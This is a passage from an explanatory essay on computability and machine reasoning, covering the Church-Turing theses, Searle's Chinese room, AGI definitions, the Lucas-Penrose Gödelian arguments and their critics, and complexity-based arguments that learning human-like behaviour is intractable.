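# Limits of computation and the prospects for human-like general reasoning in machines

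## Computation, general reasoning and four kinds of limit

Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a machine could reason as generally as a person does. The question is older than the field of artificial intelligence (AI). Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper helped found the theory of computation, was already speculating about machine intelligence in the early 1940s. The field got its name from a 1955 research proposal which, as Rapaport recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

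Since then, critics have argued that some part of human thought cannot be described this way. They point to mathematical insight, common sense, the ability to guess a good explanation, and the complexity of minds and their surroundings. Many AI researchers expect machines to match people within years or decades. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "machines cannot do this" can mean that the task is logically impossible, that it would take too much computation, that one kind of program cannot do it, or that no machine can do it yet.

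### Turing machines and two theses

Computation, as Turing used the word, is work that a clerk could do by rote. Logicians call a procedure for such work an "effective method". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces the result in a finite number of steps, requires nothing beyond pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. Long multiplication meets these conditions, but working out why a friend is upset does not appear to.

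A Turing machine is a simple model of that clerk. It has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner is always in one of a finite set of internal states. At each step, a table of instructions specifies what to write on the square, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol on the square. A machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only two rules: if it reads a stroke, it moves right; if it reads a blank, it prints a stroke and stops. Machines for more complex tasks have longer tables but work in the same way. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and does what that machine would do. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

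The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning any method that can be followed by rote. Nobody has found a counterexample, and the quite different definitions of calculability that Church, Turing and other logicians proposed provably pick out the same set of functions. But the thesis itself links a precise notion to an informal one, and agreement among definitions does not rule out a shared mistake. Turing described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". Saul Kripke and some other logicians have since argued that a proof is possible, though each proposed proof needs a further premise about what rote calculation involves.

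That thesis is about clerks. It leaves open what some other kind of machine, or a brain, might do. For that one needs a much stronger claim, versions of which the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram published separately in 1985. In a recent wording, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. (The wording stops short of perfect simulation because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while a Turing machine works in discrete steps.)

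This physical thesis is a conjecture about nature. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Quantized* that one could hope to derive it from the laws of physics, rather than rely on informal arguments as Turing did. So far nobody has derived or refuted it. In 1981 the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards showed that a familiar wave equation can turn computable starting conditions into behaviour that violates the thesis, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. Quantum computers are not a counterexample because, as Nielsen explains, ordinary machines could in principle simulate the same processes, though some of them far more slowly.

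People often confuse the two theses. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the physical thesis is true, some program could simulate a brain as closely as one likes, given enough time and memory, and could then match a person's outward performance. The Church–Turing thesis alone does not imply this. Anyone who holds that no computer could ever perform as people do must therefore reject the physical thesis, at least for brains. This is one difficulty for Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that nobody can model a mind.

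### Undecidable and intractable problems

A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no single procedure answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a procedure, H, always got this right. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", D loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, either answer from H is therefore wrong, which proves that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem.

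The theorem concerns all programs at once, and many individual cases are easy. The stroke-adding machine, for example, obviously stops. Other cases are hard for anybody. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will run forever, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove this. Kurt Gödel's closely related incompleteness theorem is the starting point of the best-known argument that human mathematicians can outdo any machine.

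An *intractable* problem has a procedure that always works, but the time or memory it needs grows so fast with the size of the input that large cases are out of reach. For example, a truth table can show whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever values its variables take, because it has a row for every combination of true and false. Three variables make eight rows, and each further variable doubles the number. A hundred variables make about 10<sup>30</sup> rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all.

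No known method is fast on every such formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Yet software routinely solves formulas with thousands of variables, because the ones engineers encounter tend to have structure that a program can exploit. Intractability usually describes the worst cases, so anyone who argues that it limits machines still has to show that the cases people care about are that hard.

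### Kinds of reasoning

General reasoning is harder to define than computation. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) compares. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If every shop in town shuts on Sundays and today is Sunday, then the town bakery is shut. Induction relies on observed frequencies. If the 8.15 train has been late on most mornings this month, it will probably be late tomorrow. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, someone who finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton in the morning concludes that a housemate got up for a midnight snack.

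Causal reasoning overlaps with these and concerns what would happen if somebody changed something. On days when many people carry umbrellas, the streets are often wet, but handing out umbrellas will not wet the streets. A record of umbrellas and wet streets shows only that the two occur together, so the reasoner has to add some idea of what causes what.

Abduction includes both thinking up hypotheses and judging which one best explains the evidence. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier had to think of an unseen eighth planet before anyone could weigh that idea against the alternative, that Newton's theory was false. Thinking up a hypothesis seems much less like rote work than weighing it against others.

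Strict reasoning is not always easier for a computer than looser reasoning. Deduction is the strictest kind, but Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no effective method can tell, for every formula of standard first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. Choosing the best explanation is a looser kind of reasoning, yet a very small program can do it when given a short list and a fixed scoring rule.

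### Four strengths of claim

In its strongest form, the claim that "machines cannot do original mathematics" asserts a *limit in principle*, meaning that no computer of any size or design could do it. Since computability is a mathematical notion, Rapaport argues, only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of human thought is not computable, and no such argument has gained the general acceptance that the halting proof has. Rapaport was writing the "yes" side of a debate book, but the demand for such an argument is reasonable, because the failure of existing programs, however many, does not show that every possible program would fail.

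The same sentence can assert a *limit in practice*. On this reading, some computer could do original mathematics, but nobody can obtain the computing time, data or models it would take. Supporting this claim requires estimating how fast the work of finding a proof grows with the difficulty of the theorem, and whether the theorems mathematicians want are among those that take a lot of work. A better algorithm can change the estimate.

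An *architecture limit* is narrower, applying to one design or training method, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A proof or a series of experiments can support it, but neither would carry over to a different design, or even to the same design with extra memory or outside tools. The weakest claim is that no system has done original mathematics *yet*. A search of the record is enough to support this claim, which should state the date it applies to.

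Failures and successes are very unequal as evidence about these claims. If machines prove nothing new this year, that supports the "not yet" claim and does little for the rest. If one machine proves one new theorem, that refutes the claims in principle, in practice and "not yet", and also the architecture claim if the machine has that architecture. A more careful sentence, such as "machines cannot do mathematics as broadly as people do", would survive. A defender of the original sentence could then only grant that the machine produced a valid proof and deny that it understood any of it.

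### Performance and understanding

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known case for separating the two in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols to other symbols purely by shape. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the papers contain a story and questions about it, and his replies are answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running the program would do without understanding the story, the questions or his own answers.

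Searle argues against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes his argument in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false. Much of the dispute is over whether Searle is the system that runs the program or only part of it.

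The systems reply holds that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the man, the rulebook and the scratch paper understand Chinese together. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Critics such as David Cole and Ned Block respond that two minds might share one head. Cole points out that if someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?", the reply will not give Searle's height. On this "virtual mind" view, the running program may create someone who understands Chinese, whether or not the operator does.

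Other critics change the set-up. The robot reply puts the computer in a body with cameras and arms, so that it can connect the word for hamburger with hamburgers. Searle responds that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. Another reply has the computer simulate a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle objects that a man could run the same simulation with water pipes and valves, and he finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. His argument here relies heavily on intuitions about very strange cases, and some critics reject it for that reason.

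Whoever is right, the Chinese room argument does not limit what machines can do. Searle assumes that the room's answers are flawless, and the thought experiment depends on that assumption. He replies "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, because human beings are such machines, but he denies that running a program could ever be enough by itself for thinking. One can accept all of this and still expect computers to prove theorems, run laboratories or do any office job.

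### What counts as general

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed precise definition. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad, equally weighted abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception. The tests are adapted from ones designed for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these scores matter less now than how uneven the results were across abilities. The models did well on tasks that drew on knowledge and badly at storing long-term memories.

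*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, instead defines AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also describes a stricter standard, which requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that forgot every conversation would score lower on Hendrycks's scale but might still do most paid work, if employers kept notes for it. A system that matched an educated adult in all ten abilities could still fall well short of the best professionals.

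Even a single term can be defined inconsistently. In one chapter Sarma and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys, as carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human, but in their summary they define it as outperforming humans at every task. Such differences can shift forecasts by decades and allow announcements that nobody can check. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, objected within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

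All these standards compare machines with people, whose reasoning is limited and uneven. No one can fill in a truth table for a hundred variables. No single person could do most professions as well as the people who practise them. When people settle on the best explanation, they choose among the few they have thought of, so their choice may be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". No one has shown that people can solve the halting problem for every program. If an argument against human-like machines relies on a task that no machine can do perfectly, or in every case, it therefore also needs the premise that people can.

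## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have each argued that, for any machine that produces truths of arithmetic, there is a truth that a person can see but the machine will never produce. This truth comes from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If Lucas and Penrose are right, no machine can, even in principle, do everything that people can.

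### The theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and contains enough arithmetic, which roughly means adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation in it. For every such F, some true statement of arithmetic, usually written G(F), has no proof in F.

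Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about whole numbers. He then built G(F) so that, under this code, it means "this statement has no proof in F". If G(F) did have a proof in F, then F would also contain a proof that G(F) has one, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic. That second proof would be a proof that G(F) is false, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G(F) has no proof in F, and G(F) is true because that is what it states.

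Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. In an inconsistent system of the standard kind, every statement has a proof, including G(F). Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, points out that arithmetic with addition alone has a complete set of axioms, and that incompleteness appears once multiplication is included. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would also give a complete system, but no program could list those axioms.

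The self-referring step in the proof, called diagonalization, also shows that the halting problem is undecidable. It applies even to a program that may decline to answer. Suppose a program A examines other programs, always outputs either "halts" or "don't know", and is never wrong. Now suppose a program G runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and otherwise stops. Since A is never wrong, it must output "don't know", so G halts but A cannot report that it does. Anyone can confirm that G halts by running it.

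Gödel's own case is harder. G(F) amounts to the claim that a search through all the proofs in F for a proof of G(F) never stops, and running the search for a million years would not establish that. Elementary arithmetic proves that G(F) is equivalent to the statement "F is consistent", so being sure of G(F) requires being sure that F is consistent. Since a consistent F cannot prove G(F), it cannot prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

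### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine works from a definite set of rules and starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because minds can.
3. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent machine would be no model of the mind.
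4. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
5. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
6. So the machine is not equivalent to the mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

Lucas denies only that one machine could do everything a mind can. He expected machines to outdo people in most of arithmetic and accepted that someone might build a machine to simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour, so AI proofs of open mathematical problems do not refute him. An engineer may add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system, which has a new unprovable truth. The same is true of a machine programmed to keep adding such truths forever. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he points to something it cannot do.

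Alan Turing had already replied to this argument in 1950. As Lucas quotes him, someone who catches a machine out has scored a "petty triumph" over that one machine, and people often give wrong answers too. Lucas answers, correctly, that he only has to beat whichever machine somebody claims is equivalent to a mind. If a person could outdo each machine, taken one at a time, that person would not be equivalent to any of them. Turing's remark about human error is more damaging, because it raises the question of whether people can do this.

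### Knowing that a reasoner is consistent

Lucas can use Gödel's theorem to show that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. As Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, F can prove this conditional too. Lucas's whole argument therefore depends on his knowing that F is consistent, because otherwise a machine working in F can go as far as he does. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, the AI pioneer McCarthy (2006) recalls a dialogue he wrote between Penrose and a computer program. The program offers to use any formalization of arithmetic Penrose likes, provided that Penrose vouches for its consistency.

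It can be hard to be confident that a system is consistent. The German logician Gottlob Frege was as careful as anyone, yet his system of logic turned out to be inconsistent. Krajewski gives the example of NF, a set theory devised by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. When Krajewski wrote, logicians still did not know whether NF was consistent, so nobody could say whether its Gödel statement was true, even by looking at NF from the outside.

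Lucas conceded that there is "no absolute proof" that a given machine is consistent. At best, he wrote, we can say that it is consistent provided we are. He then argued that we are entitled to call ourselves consistent. People do contradict themselves, he said, but their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", and they withdraw one of the two claims when they notice. A truly inconsistent machine would allow any assertion at all. He added that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all.

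These are good reasons to hope that human reasoning is consistent, but Lucas's argument requires more than hope. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that our beliefs might contain a contradiction so deep that nobody ever draws a conclusion from it, and that having to assume something does not make it true. Lucas adds that a mind may support its own consistency with informal arguments from outside any system. But if he means arguments that no machine could reproduce, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

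The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Paul Benacerraf put the doubt in different ways. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. He also objected that a machine might be consistent without our being able to tell. Benacerraf argued in 1967 that to write down your own Gödel statement you would need to understand your own program, which might be far too complicated. You could then be a machine without knowing which one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help you write the statement down, but that would not show it to be true.

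In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and parodied it with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts the sentence, he contradicts himself, so he cannot consistently assert it. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so, yet it would be odd to conclude that his mind is inferior to everyone else's. Penrose calls such sentences a travesty of the argument because they resemble "This sentence is false", and he has a point, since G(F), by contrast, is an ordinary statement about whole numbers. Whiteley's sentence is best taken as an illustration of how little it means to be unable to assert one particular truth about oneself.

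Krajewski has a refutation that makes no assumption about whether people are consistent. Suppose Lucas has a method for answering anyone who names a machine. Number all the possible machines, and let R(n) be the statement he gives in reply to machine n. Krajewski assumes three things:

- A program could work out R(n) from n, as one can with Gödel's recipe.
- Lucas has a reply to every consistent machine at least.
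- If machine n is consistent, R(n) is not among the statements it produces.

Lucas's replies need not be true. A program can compute them, so some machine, say number k, produces all of them and nothing else. If the replies were consistent with one another, k would be a consistent machine, and R(k), Lucas's reply to machine k, would have to be a statement that k does not produce. But k produces every reply, including R(k). The replies are therefore inconsistent, and anyone who accepts them all is committed to a contradiction.

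Lucas could give up the assumption that a program could compute his replies, but then he is assuming that the mind is not mechanical. He could reply only to machines that he knows to be consistent, but then he has not beaten the others. He also cannot insist that his opponent name only consistent machines, because no program can list exactly those, so he would be crediting his opponent with a non-mechanical power. Lucas's method therefore cannot show that minds are not machines, though, as Krajewski himself says, this does not show that they are.

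### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and, at greater length, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He is concerned with what mathematicians as a community could establish in principle. His claim needs only statements of one simple kind, that a particular computation never halts. His main argument goes like this:

1. Suppose an algorithm F captures every way in which mathematicians could establish such statements.
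2. Their methods are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths, so F is sound.
3. If mathematicians could know that F is sound, they would know that G(F) is true, which F cannot prove. So they cannot know that F is sound.
4. It is not credible that mathematicians rely on an algorithm whose soundness they could never know.
5. So there is no such algorithm.

Chalmers accepts everything up to step 3, and thinks an advocate of AI should too, but he disputes step 4. Penrose pictures F as a list of axioms and rules that a mathematician could inspect and approve one by one. But F might be a simulation of an entire brain. Logicians know how to turn any such program into axioms and rules, though the rules might be as complicated as the brain. Putnam made a similar objection, which Krajewski develops: people could have the full text of a program and still have no idea what it does.

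Penrose (1996) grants that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but questions whether it is plausible. He argues that natural selection is an unlikely source, because the algorithm would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open, and such questions played no part in the survival of our remote ancestors. If AI researchers built it, they would know the procedures that produced it, however complicated the result. To the objection that mathematicians make errors, he replies that they can correct them by a standard they are somehow able to perceive. If mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, he adds, most of science would be undermined too.

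These are fair points, and the last is a good reason not to rely only on Putnam's inconsistent machines. But relying on them makes the argument a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof. The point about evolution is also weaker than it seems. Penrose thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which later proved useful in mathematics, but his opponents can say the same about a general, computable ability to learn. Knowing how engineers trained a machine also does not establish that all its conclusions are true.

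Penrose has a further argument, which most reviewers overlooked. It tries to do without any inspection of F:

1. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F captures every method of proof open to me.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F".
3. Then G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true if I am F, and F′ was supposed to capture reasoning of that sort.
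5. So I am not F, whichever system F may be.

Chalmers took this argument much more seriously and traced the problem to step 2, where the speaker is certain of his own soundness. With help from Daryl McCullough, another reviewer of the book, he showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose a reasoner can do arithmetic, can draw simple inferences and knows what it believes. There is then a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would also believe that it believed S, so its beliefs would be contradictory. The reasoner can see this and is certain that it is consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so it now believes S and has contradicted itself. The derivation never assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no reason to reject the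 idea that people are computers. It may just mean that nobody can be that certain of their own soundness.

Penrose answers Chalmers that the reasoner must make only assertions of the form "this computation never halts". If the reasoner is not a computer, S does not have that form, so the contradiction does not arise. He describes an imaginary oracle that announces all the true statements of this form and privately reflects, without paradox, that it is always right. This answer works for a non-computable reasoner, but Krajewski replies that a computable one can escape the contradiction too. To get a contradiction, mathematicians must know that the particular program F is sound. If F describes their own methods but they do not know that it does, they can be sure of those methods and unsure about F. Krajewski also reports work by the logician Peter Koellner, who formalized statements about what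 is knowable and found that strict versions of Lucas's argument and of both of Penrose's fail.

In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Feferman found a series of mistakes in the technical parts of *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose wrongly claimed, for example, that a consistent system stays consistent when one adds the statement that it is consistent. Adding the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic gives a system that is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, though it contains a falsehood. Adding the statement that this new system is consistent then implies that arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that they did not refute the argument. Feferman found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration rather than mechanical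 search, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel firmly believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture that Krajewski quotes, he concluded only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about equations in whole numbers, or both. By "absolutely" he meant that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle them.

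To see why, suppose that a machine produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that people could ever prove, and that these statements are consistent. The machine has a Gödel statement, which one can write as the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. The claim is true, but the machine never produces it, so people could never prove it.

The theorem does not settle which half of the disjunction holds. Gödel was convinced that no absolutely unsolvable problems exist, which would mean that the human mind surpasses any finite machine, but he offered no proof. He later told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience. But he said they could never prove that it was equivalent, or that everything it produced was correct. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman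 quotes, added that it is not obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine. A machine of the kind the theorem covers has a definite set of outputs, and there is no obvious equivalent for mathematicians, who doubt some of their claims and take them back.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems. The two computer scientists, who first posted the paper in 2025, consider a system that may either answer a question or say "don't know". They define three properties:

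- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes, so a system that always says "don't know" is accurate.
- A group of people *trusts* the system if they all assume that it is accurate. Their reasons may be good or bad.
- The system is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to some instance of the task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance.

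They prove that no system can have all three. One of the tasks they use is program verification, meaning deciding whether a program halts on every input. If the system A always replies and uses no randomness, the program G described above is enough for the proof. To cover other systems, they use a program that takes two inputs, a program P and a record T. It checks whether T is a genuine step-by-step record of A's run on P, ending in the answer that P always halts. If it isn't, the program stops. Otherwise, it runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the result with "Not" put in front.

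If A is accurate, this program always halts, because it checks the record in finite time and runs P only if A has certified that P always halts. But A can never certify that this program always halts. If it did, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that certification. The program would then run itself on the same input and return something different from what it returns, which is impossible.

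People who trust A can assume it is accurate, which gives them a short proof that the program always halts. A can never give that answer, so it is not human-level.

The proof needs all three properties. If nobody trusts the system, nobody has the premise needed to prove what A misses. Such a system would be much like the machine Gödel described to Wang. If the system is sometimes wrong, the theorem sets no limit on what it can solve, even if people trust it. An accurate, trusted system is possible if it leaves unanswered some questions that people can settle.

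People have the edge here because they make an assumption about A. A different AI system that made the same assumption could write the same short proof. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore say that their result does not separate humans from machines in general, and they distinguish it from the claims of Lucas and Penrose. Engineers could also train a new version of A to handle the troublesome program, though someone could then write another such program for that version.

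The definitions are very strict. A system that gives one wrong answer in a trillion is not accurate, so the theorem does not apply to it. Missing a single contrived program also means a system is not human-level, even if it solves every problem that anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions might be compatible and still useful. The difficulty also arises with finite time limits. For any limit, they construct a program that people who trust A can quickly prove will not halt within that time. An accurate A must say "don't know" unless it runs for nearly that long itself.

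They also relax accuracy to a form of calibration. A program that uses random numbers may halt on some runs and not on others. If, on repeated runs, the system says that a program halts with probability p, then the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They show that for any calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. The proof is like the earlier ones, except that the program runs the system many times to estimate how often it gives a certain answer.

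This condition tolerates some errors but is much stricter than what forecasters usually mean by calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance, though she may be badly wrong about any particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan's condition has to hold for every program. If a program has no random steps and never halts, the system may output "halts" on at most a quarter of the system's runs. A system that is right on average but occasionally confident and wrong does not meet the condition, so the theorem does not limit it.

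### Any fixed reasoner

The incompleteness theorems apply to any reasoner whose conclusions a program could list, whether it is a language model that answers by fixed rules or the whole community of mathematicians. If its conclusions about arithmetic form a consistent system, it will never reach some truths, including its own consistency. Lucas and his critics disagree about whether human conclusions could be listed in this way. But Chalmers's derivation does not need that condition, so even a non-mechanical mind would have trouble being certain of its own consistency. McCullough drew the same lesson from Penrose's book. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Ravi Sarma, 2006) quotes McCullough describing the result as a limit on "our abilities to reason about our own reasoning process", and not on computers relative to people.

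A reasoner can always go further by accepting new axioms. In 1939 Turing studied what happens if one keeps adding consistency statements as axioms, beyond any finite number of stages. This process can reach every truth of the form "this computation never halts", but as Feferman explains, no algorithm can lay out all the stages in advance. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that people, too, must reach a point where they no longer know how to continue.

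Logicians can also check a system from outside it. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that elementary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that elementary arithmetic cannot prove. Anyone who doubted arithmetic's consistency would then have to decide whether to trust Gentzen's principle.

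## The argument that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that no machine could reason as people do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that some machine could, but argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time. They claim to have proved that training an AI on examples of human behaviour until it behaves like a person is intractable. This would be a practical limit, but it would apply to every training method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

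### Exponential growth

Faster hardware hardly helps when the number of steps a method takes doubles with every extra bit of input, as the size of a truth table does with every extra variable. A computer that carries out 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would take about a millisecond to carry out 2<sup>50</sup> steps but about 40,000 years to carry out 2<sup>100</sup>. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more bits in the same time. By contrast, a method that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps on an input of n bits takes only a million steps for 100 bits. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n.

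Proving directly that a problem has no fast method is very difficult, so computer scientists compare problems instead. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for them all. The common belief that no such method exists, written as P ≠ NP, remains unproved. Two lesser hardness assumptions, the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, turned out in October 2026 to be false.

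### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and enjoys better conditions than any real engineer:

- Ingenia can draw random, unbiased examples of what people do in different situations.
- The examples contain no errors, noise or irrelevant detail.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, at no cost.
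- A program that would meet the standard definitely exists.
- The program only has to do slightly better than guessing, and Ingenia's method only has to find it some of the time.

Ingenia's training and test situations come from the same source, so Ingenia does not face distribution shift either (a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it later meets). The team reasons that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who train their systems on text from the internet.

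The team calls the task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of the same kind. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that people might show in situation s. A probability distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up among the examples. Given a way of sampling from D and a size limit K, Ingenia has to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that satisfies

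Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat guessing. Ingenia's method must find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

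This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, 64 of which are human-like in any given situation. A random guess then succeeds 6.25% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/n<sup>2</sup>, A needs to succeed only 6.26% of the time. The team also allows A to run quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding the program.

### How the proof works

The team shows that AI-by-Learning is at least as hard as another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The examples in this problem are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. There is a guarantee that one of two cases holds:

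- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>1−c</sup></sup>, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the chance case quickly becomes negligible as n grows. With c = 1/2, it is about one in a thousand when n is 100, and about one in 10<sup>30</sup> when n is 10,000. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different.

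Now suppose that somebody had a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. It could be turned to Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, so that there are only two possible behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times, which yields many programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

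In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so each run of M has some probability of finding one that beats guessing. Even if that probability is only 1%, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the chance case, no small program clearly beats guessing, so M cannot find one. The answer is therefore almost always right, and M would provide a fast method for an NP-hard problem. If no such method exists, M does not exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

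In the perfect case of Hirahara's hard examples, y can depend on whether the number of ones at certain positions in x is odd or even. Standard algebra finds a rule of this kind quickly, and the rule can be written in about n bits. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job. Ingenia would have no trouble with these examples if K were a little above n. Real engineers, whose largest models contain about a trillion adjustable numbers, do not need the shortest possible program.

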